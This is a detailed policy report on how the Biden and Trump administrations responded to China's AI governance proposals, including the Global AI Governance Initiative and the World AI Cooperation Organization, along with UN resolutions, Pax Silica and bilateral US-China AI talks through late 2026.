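# How the US government characterizes China's global AI governance initiatives

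## What China has proposed and who speaks for the United States

AI governance means the laws, technical standards and institutions with which governments try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Since 2023 China has made three proposals for governing AI worldwide. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI), a set of principles. In July 2025 China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point program for carrying out those principles, and on the same day proposed an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China founded WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026.

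American responses have varied with the speaker. The Biden administration held talks with China but also raised objections, while the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI and built its own coalition. A recurring charge in Washington is that China's AI diplomacy is a cover for authoritarian control. Some of these statements address a Chinese proposal by name, while others concern China in general or any attempt to govern AI internationally.

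### The principles of 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the Secretary-General with a cover note, the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The GAIGI consists of 11 paragraphs of suggestions, has no signatories, and is not binding on anyone, including China.

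China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, China calls for a "people-centered approach", meaning AI that increases human wellbeing, and for AI "for good", in line with international law. Several paragraphs deal with safety, asking countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk, keep AI under human control at all times, and be prudent about military uses. Similar language could appear in most Western statements on AI.

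The paragraph on sovereignty is more distinctive. It calls for countries that supply AI products and services abroad to "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. On this principle, a company that offers a chatbot abroad would follow the host country's law on what the chatbot may discuss, whether or not that law is liberal.

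China has since folded the idea into a broader term, "digital sovereignty". In a position paper for a UN meeting on information security in July 2026, it wrote that countries "all have the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology and should respect one another's digital sovereignty. Europeans use the same phrase mostly to mean control over their own infrastructure and data, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which quotes the position paper. China uses it to mean a right that each state holds against other states. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks that in practice the principle means deference to state control of information.

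The GAIGI also calls for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and for AI technology to be available on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country here, but it seems to allude to US controls on advanced chip exports to China, which the Commerce Department had tightened on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech.

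The GAIGI gives the United Nations a smaller role than later summaries suggest. In it, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about creating an international institution to govern AI, and a greater voice for developing countries. The text does not give the UN a "central role". In September 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) used stronger wording, calling the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, also goes further, listing recognition of the UN's central role among the points of Xi's July 2026 speech.

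### The action plan of 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan covers infrastructure, uses of AI in particular sectors, data quality and security, open-source cooperation, sustainability and the gap between rich and poor countries, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary by the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates US work on technical standards.

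Two parts go further than the GAIGI, and one is about standards. China wants to work through the established bodies that set technical specifications for products, and it names the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency; ISO, which covers industry in general; and the IEC, which covers electrical technology. It wants them to write and revise standards faster on security, industrial uses and ethics. Specifications have large commercial effects, since they affect whose products work together and whose must be redesigned.

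The other part is about equipment. China's action plan gives developing countries priority for help with clean electricity, networks, data centers and computing power, along with technology transfer and training. It also calls for a unified system of standards for computing power. A country that accepted the whole offer could receive infrastructure and standards as a package, though ANSI's summary includes no requirement that the supplier be Chinese.

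### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China said it proposed WAICO in response to a call from the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, to close the digital divide, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). ANSI's summary says the proposal also aimed to help prevent a few countries or corporations from monopolizing AI. Xi promoted WAICO at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' portion, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

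On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the GAIGI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That description fits WAICO's aims but not how it was created. In 2023 China had spoken of an institution that would emerge from discussions at the UN, whereas WAICO began with an invitation from China.

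Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyzes the agreement article by article. Article 2 lists WAICO's purposes as human-centered AI available to all, wider international cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, a narrower AI divide, and joint work on risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, support training and open-source projects, and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. It will also "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. If WAICO ever competes with the bodies where the United States has a seat, such as the ITU, it will probably be through this coordination.

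Members have few hard obligations. They pay annual dues on a scale that borrows from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and must give at least a year's notice before leaving. Magliveras reports no clause requiring members to regulate AI in a particular way or buy Chinese technology, but he raises the possibility that WAICO could later produce binding principles without a new treaty.

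A Council makes decisions and needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It must try for consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those could decide if nobody abstained. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China. China's influence would more likely come from being the host and having the most AI to offer.

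Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The table uses the regional grouping in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that tracks standards work in China.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
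| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
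| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of these 37 countries belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Kazakhstan signed three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but more than a third of those people live in China.

The count had reached 38 by mid-August and was still 38 on 9 November 2026, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave reporters the figure, as Xinhua's Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo also said that China had been the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature had done so three days earlier, in a one-sentence decision that appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO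 had almost certainly not been formally established by early November, and Guo spoke of the work of setting it up. Magliveras worries that with only three members a single vote could carry a decision. With two members present, that could happen only if the other abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. But he is right that a body that starts with three members has little claim to speak for the world until others ratify.

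WAICO's day-to-day work is also unclear. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Today. These are China's pledges, and it could keep them without WAICO. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suspects that the organization is mostly a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries.

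### Who speaks for the United States

The president conducts American foreign policy, so a White House strategy or order is the closest thing to a US position. The Trump administration published one such strategy, America's AI Action Plan ("the US plan"), on 23 July 2025. White House staff also sometimes speak abroad. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave the American remarks at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation.

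The State Department speaks for the US government to other governments and coordinates Pax Silica. Its papers count as official US statements once it has issued them. ChinaTechNews describes a draft State Department letter that would warn countries against "duplicative initiatives". The intended recipients were the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a non-binding text in favor of light regulation that 35 countries, including the United States, signed in June 2026. As of mid-August the department had not sent the letter, and the draft mentions neither China nor WAICO. The letter is therefore poor evidence of an official American view of WAICO, though its target may be obvious.

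The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. When CAISI publishes results on a Chinese model, it is describing the model, not commenting directly on Chinese diplomacy.

Congress speaks as a whole only when both chambers pass a bill or a resolution. A report that a committee adopts by vote represents that committee, while a letter, speech or report that a chair or another member issues alone represents only that member. Committees also invite academics, company executives and think-tank researchers to give their own views at hearings, often choosing people who disagree with each other. They publish this testimony whether or not any member accepts it, so it does not represent Congress's position. Officials who testify for an executive department speak for the administration, which clears their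 prepared statements in advance.

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The USCC is not a congressional committee, and none of its 12 members serves in Congress. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate each choose three commissioners. The USCC holds hearings with its own witnesses and sends Congress an annual report with nonbinding recommendations.

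### Timeline

In July 2025, the White House published the US plan three days before Li presented China's action plan and China proposed WAICO, so the US plan was not a reply to either. Of the three Chinese proposals, only the GAIGI was public when the US plan came out.

| Date | Country | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 October 2023 | China | Xi announces the GAIGI |
| May 2024 | Both | US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva |
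| 23 July 2025 | United States | The White House publishes the US plan |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Li presents China's action plan; China proposes WAICO |
| December 2025 | United States | The State Department launches Pax Silica |
| June 2026 | United States | The United States and 34 other countries sign the AI Opportunity Statement |
| 16 July 2026 | China | China and 28 other countries sign the WAICO agreement |
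| 23 July 2026 | China | China releases its position paper on digital sovereignty |
| August 2026 | United States | The press reports the State Department's unsent draft letter |
| 6 November 2026 | China | China's legislature ratifies the WAICO agreement |

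## How the Biden administration combined talks with objections

Between the announcement of the GAIGI in October 2023 and the end of President Biden's term in January 2025, his administration held formal talks with China on AI, supported a Chinese resolution at the UN and reached an understanding with Xi about nuclear weapons. Over the same period, it accused China of misusing AI and wrote rules with US allies. Officials saw no contradiction in doing both. In their main public statements, they criticized China's conduct and its vision of technology but did not name the GAIGI.

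### The case for talking to a rival

Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, explained the reasoning to senators on 15 November 2023, the day Biden met Xi in California. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Fick said that controlling access to advanced software is "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". He noted that North Korea had built nuclear weapons despite poverty and sanctions, and said that software is easier. He concluded that the United States had to innovate faster than its rivals, restrict exports of the most advanced chips where that worked, and agree with its partners on norms of responsible behavior.

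The norms began with voluntary commitments by leading AI companies to make their models safe and secure and to help users recognize AI-generated content. The G7 drew on these commitments for an international code of conduct in October 2023, and Fick wanted other governments to build on them too. He did not expect China to comply, but he argued that if a broad coalition accepted the norms, the United States would have "the legitimacy and the moral authority" to call out countries that broke them.

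In February 2024, Seth Center, the State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology, said, "AI safety and risk, this truly needs to be a global conversation," according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’*. He said China should be included because Chinese companies were developing powerful systems, so the United States shared an interest with China, as with every other country, in managing the risks. He expected countries to keep writing different laws.

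Together these arguments make a reasonable case. Rules that only American and allied companies follow do nothing about a dangerous system built in China. Two governments can also share information about accidents without agreeing about free speech, so the United States could discuss risk with China and still write the rules on rights with its partners. But some subjects involve both risk and rights, which makes them hard to separate. For example, one government might treat disinformation as a safety risk, while another may see that concern as a pretext for censorship.

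### Objections to China, but not to the GAIGI

Xi had announced the GAIGI four weeks before the Senate hearing, but Fick did not mention it or China in his prepared statement. He warned of "adversaries and competitors" who put authoritarian tactics above democratic values. When Senator Robert Menendez asked what would happen if China pioneered the world's AI rules, Fick recommended better regulation at home and uniting with allies against "the PRC [People's Republic of China] model."

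The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, published on 6 May 2024, set out the administration's charges more fully. Its sections on AI governance and technical standards do not mention the GAIGI either. The department accused Russia and China of using the UN and similar forums to win over developing countries and "advance an authoritarian agenda". It also accused China of trying to redefine "democracy" and "human rights" in UN texts, including the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that countries were then negotiating. It wrote that Chinese companies were exporting both surveillance technology and China's approach to regulation, and accused China of using its economic influence to compel support for its proposals on technical standards.

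The State Department's charge about the UN is the most relevant to the GAIGI, in which China asks for discussions at the UN and a greater voice for developing countries. But the department did not connect the two. It criticized how China behaves in international bodies, and most of that criticism would apply even if Xi had never announced the GAIGI.

The strategy also criticizes "digital sovereignty", a term China now uses for its own principle. But the State Department was objecting to "close partners and allies", citing digital services taxes and rules that keep data inside a country. As an alternative, it proposed "digital solidarity", meaning mutual help among countries that respect rights. Fick had made the same complaint about European allies at the Senate hearing.

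The GAIGI received a direct answer from outside the government. *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, quotes China's stated opposition to using AI for disinformation and replies that "China is lying", because Chinese state actors were already using generative AI to spread it. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who wrote it, wanted Biden to warn Xi that AI-enabled interference in the 2024 US elections would meet a strong response, according to The Washington Times (2023). This would have held China to what the GAIGI says. Administration officials did not explain their silence on the initiative, but they may have preferred not to give it publicity.

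### The Geneva talks

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 meeting that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The White House kept expectations low. The day before the talks, the National Security Council's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described them only as an exchange of views on how each government understood and sought to address the risks.

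The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior White House official for technology and national security, and Center led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet in China.

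Each government published its own account of the talks. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and reported that the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not specify the type of misuse or who else was responsible. The State Department's strategy, published eight days earlier, suggests some possibilities, such as surveillance and covert influence operations. American officials may have been more specific in private, but outsiders could not check such a general accusation.

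In China's account, as translated by Geopolitechs, the Chinese side "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. The account gave no details either, though China had often protested against US chip export controls, and Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023.

The two accounts also differ on who should govern AI. China repeated the GAIGI's language about people-centered AI "for good" and called for the UN to play a leading role. The White House did not mention the UN and wrote of building a global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the US-sponsored resolution that the General Assembly had just adopted. Both governments accepted that AI brings risks as well as benefits, but neither reported an agreement or a date for another meeting.

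### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted that resolution, its first devoted to AI, on 21 March 2024. In FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*, a senior official said American drafters had started from the definitions of trustworthy AI in Biden's executive order of October 2023 and looked for wording other countries could accept. The work took more than three months and drew comments from 120 countries. The official said the text included suggestions from China, Russia and Cuba, and that the United States had deliberately left out military uses.

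A week before the vote, the United States made a statement on behalf of itself and 54 co-sponsors, including Britain, South Korea and Singapore. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) published it as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. China came later, and the official record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024) lists it with 70 other countries that became sponsors after the United States had submitted the draft. Bloomberg (2024) reported that China joined "at the last minute".

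American officials explained the resolution much as Center had explained the need to talk to China. The White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) says Biden had gone to the General Assembly "to have a truly global conversation" and stresses that the text makes human rights central. In the White House's *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024), Harris said she wanted "a common set of understandings" to guide all nations. The US speaker at the General Assembly said the draft built on work by the G7, the OECD and the British AI safety summit, among others. The United States was therefore bringing to the whole UN ideas it had mostly developed in smaller groups.

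China's resolution, adopted on 1 July 2024, aims to help developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan among the first sponsors, but not the United States. At least 14 of the countries on that list, including China, signed the WAICO agreement in 2026. By the day of adoption, the resolution had more than 140 sponsors, and it passed with American support, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*.

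| | US-led resolution (78/265) | Chinese-led resolution (78/311) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, by consensus | 1 July 2024, by consensus |
| Sponsors | 123 co-sponsors, including China | More than 140 |
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | AI capacity building in developing countries |
| What it asks of countries | Protect personal data and human rights; monitor AI for risks | Share knowledge and transfer technology; provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
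| Scope and force | Civilian AI; non-binding | Civilian AI; non-binding |

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two texts complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". Neither government gave up much. In March, the US speaker had stated for the record that the United States understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. If it read the July text the same way, supporting China's resolution did not commit it to transferring any technology.

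China still made use of the resolution's wording. On the day of adoption, Fu attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He argued that such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment that the resolution calls for. A few days later, Li (2024) wrote in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, a report in a Chinese state newspaper, that the resolution "embodies the core principles" of the GAIGI. Supporting the resolution was probably the closest the Biden administration came to backing anything linked by name to the GAIGI, and China made that link. Supporting capacity building is also very different from supporting the GAIGI's paragraph on sovereignty.

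The two governments disagreed more sharply about institutions. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes a confidential paper that the United States gave other governments in April 2024. In it, the United States wrote that its resolution "does not conclude that the UN system should be at the center" of countries' work on AI. The United States considered new UN panels and funds premature and preferred to use existing agencies, with the Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, looking at AI and food security. The paper was a reply to experts whom Secretary-General Guterres had appointed, and its quoted passages do not discuss China. But China took the opposite position, and that same month one of its diplomats told negotiators that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance".

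### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest result of the administration's diplomacy with China came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes this as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, consider it the most significant advance in a bilateral effort whose other results were "modest".

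Press reports had predicted a pledge of this kind before the November 2023 summit, but the two leaders only recognized a need to address AI risks. Menendez asked Fick at the time how anyone would enforce such a promise. Fick called it "exactly the right" question and referred him to other State Department officials. Such a promise is hard to enforce because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what software does inside a command system. Senator Edward Markey worried instead that a leader's word does not bind later presidents, and he wanted a US law to keep a human in the decision.

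The administration worked with its partners to write principles for other military uses of AI. By November 2023, 45 countries were working with the United States on its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. China was not one of them. The number later rose to 55. The nuclear understanding shows that the US and Chinese governments could still agree on a narrow danger without agreeing on wider rules.

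### Whether the talks gave China standing

Critics in Washington mostly doubted that China would keep a bargain. Senator James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, told Fick that China had "no boundaries" on international norms. He asked how anyone could make countries behave in a locked laboratory when they did not behave in public. Benjamin Cardin, the committee's Democratic chairman, pressed for enforceable measures because he did not expect China to follow voluntary ones.

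A more basic objection, which applies even if China signs nothing, is that by treating China as a partner on AI safety, the United States lent standing to a government it accused of abusing the technology. China could then present itself to other countries as a responsible AI power. Its account of the Geneva talks did roughly this, combining a commitment to people-centered AI with a complaint about American pressure.

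The administration answered that talks did not imply approval. Fick told the senators that communication with China "does not equal collaboration" but is "better than the alternative". Biden said he would "compete vigorously" with China while managing the competition to keep it from turning into conflict. His policy supports this to some extent. The Treasury proposed its investment restrictions five weeks after the Geneva talks, so the talks had evidently not won China an exemption.

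This answers the fear of concessions well, but the worry about standing less well. Fick's plan relied on calling out countries that broke the norms, but after Geneva the White House accused China of misuse without naming any specific practice. China's published account did not respond to the accusation.

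## How the Trump administration rejected global governance and built a rival coalition

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and abandoned Fick's plan for a broad coalition around shared norms. His officials rejected global governance of AI altogether and built their own coalition around supply chains and American technology. In 2026 they also opened talks with China about the dangers of AI, as Biden had done.

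### One passage in the US plan

On the website *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The third part of the plan, on diplomacy and security, includes a short passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The text of the passage appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents.

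The White House says the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN (which coordinates internet domain names) have proposed ways to govern or develop AI. It says the United States supports cooperation among like-minded nations, but that too many of these efforts have called for "burdensome regulations", promoted "cultural agendas" at odds with American values through vague codes of conduct, or been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

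Only the last complaint concerns China, and it is about companies and one type of product, which is much narrower than the heading. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7, so the White House presumably objects to those two over regulation and values. It may have had the G7's 2023 code of conduct in mind, but it gives no examples.

The passage does not mention the GAIGI, which had been public for 21 months. Some later summaries make the passage sound more pointed than it is. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the plan objects to the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party, but the passage refers to Chinese companies.

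The State and Commerce Departments are to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". To follow this instruction, officials have to take part in those bodies.

The White House also says in the plan that it wants to export the full American AI "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It warns that these countries will otherwise turn to America's rivals. It prefers to coordinate export controls through agreements among willing countries rather than rely solely on treaty bodies, and it suggests using tools such as secondary tariffs if allies sell China what the United States withholds.

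### Kratsios and Helberg on global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He also called the fear that AI threatens human survival an "ideological fixation". According to CSIS, the United States was alone in pushing back, and the next day it skipped the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. It skipped the launch although it had not forced a vote a month earlier, when the General Assembly approved the Dialogue by consensus.

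In the same debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "unilateralism and protectionism" and "high fences around a small yard", a reference to US export controls. China also warned that AI governance could become limited to a club of wealthy nations.

The American position was new for Trump. In his first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. In early 2025, his second administration declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but CSIS notes that officials had not yet rejected global governance outright.

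Kratsios gave a fuller explanation at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international forums dwell on speculative risks, which bureaucracies use as excuses to centralize power. He said the resulting rules protect incumbent companies, shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and increase the danger that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

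Kratsios then defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He argued that because no country can build everything itself, a government should adopt the best components now while its own companies catch up. This definition concerns what a country possesses, whereas China's "digital sovereignty" is a claim against other states. A government could accept both ideas, for example by buying American chips while censoring chatbot output.

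The case against central control is strong against a world regulator with binding powers, but neither the GAIGI nor the WAICO agreement creates one. Kratsios also rejected weaker arrangements, dismissing international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. But governments can agree on how to test a model or report an accident without giving anyone authority over them, and such agreements have practical value.

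Kratsios did not mention China or WAICO in New Delhi, although China had proposed WAICO seven months earlier. But he hinted at China when he promised AI "without embedded political orthodoxies" and called the United States the only AI superpower "willing and able" to empower its partners.

The United States also signed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, along with more than 80 others, including China, Russia and Iran, MeriTalk reported. The declaration is non-binding and stresses voluntary measures led by industry, which suited the administration. But it also calls for "democratizing AI resources", which is close to the GAIGI's demand for equal access. The administration was evidently willing to sign a global text with China, provided it created no rules or central body.

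Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was slightly more open to international coordination in June 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes him describing the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided. Nextgov describes these as conversations with allies, so they did not signal openness to China's proposals.

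### A coalition for supply chains

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding framework, in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to pursue joint projects and coordinate export controls.

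Pax Silica is only loosely a rival to WAICO because it deals mainly with the supply of materials and machines, while WAICO also covers training and rules. The AI Opportunity Statement overlaps more with China's initiatives because it takes a position on regulation. The State Department published the statement's text and signatories in June 2026, along with the names of ten new Pax Silica members, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

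The statement, which also appears as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has three priorities:

- **Regulation:** The signatories support rules that promote innovation and investment, and want companies and citizens to be able to test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI.
- **Supply chains:** They plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will explore exporting their AI stack together.
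- **Private industry:** They want to ease cross-border investment and widen access to computing power, and they support both open and closed models.

The signatories say only that they "plan", "seek" and "aim" to do these things. The text does not mention China or the UN, and it does not restrict which other organizations a signatory may join.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

The State Department considered adding such a restriction. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on an internal draft letter to the signatories, in a story republished as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The draft calls signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and urges countries to "choose deliberately".

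The draft was undated and did not name China. Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send it or whether officials would change it first. The headline *US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests the United States had already delivered the message, but the article describes a draft. There appears to be no later public report that the department sent it.

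Kazakhstan caused the alarm in Washington. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and the State Department celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. Its large reserves of critical minerals matter because China has near-monopolies over some minerals and used them to retaliate in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025. After joining Pax Silica, Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement, and it is the only country known to have joined both groups.

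With only one known case of overlap, the letter would have served mostly as a warning to other countries. Signing a treaty is usually only the first step, so if Kazakhstan has not ratified the WAICO agreement, it may be able to get out of it easily by declining to ratify.

The bluntest American description of China's organization in the Reuters story came from an anonymous official, who called it "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI" and said countries "can't have it both ways". The remark may well reflect the administration's view, but it is not an official position. On the record, the State Department said only that it would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

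China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicizing trade and technology, and that such actions would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". In the Chinese state media article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, Qi and Yin (2026) called the letter coercive, predicted that it would fail, and praised China's own initiatives as open. The charge of coercion has some force, because in the letter the US would have asked countries to give up one membership to keep another, even though Kratsios had told a similar audience to chart their own "national destiny".

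### Talks with China in 2026

While the administration was discouraging partners from joining WAICO, it was also arranging direct talks with China. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and the two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | The two countries will discuss best practices and how to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
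| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in any major military action | Xi calls for coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control |

China was the first to announce the AI dialogue with the United States. On 19 May, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to it during Trump's visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* collects what American officials told television interviewers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". Trump was more ambivalent,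 saying that it was hard to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing, but then that "we want to have some guardrails".

The plan led to a meeting four months later. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the upcoming talks as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI shortly before Xi reached Washington. That same week, on 18 September, a group of Democrats in Congress called for more AI diplomacy with China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

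The Washington summit added the incident channel, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts welcomed the new working groups. Still, if an AI system attacked a network in one country, a quick message through such a channel might keep the other government from being blamed.

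The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's official version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

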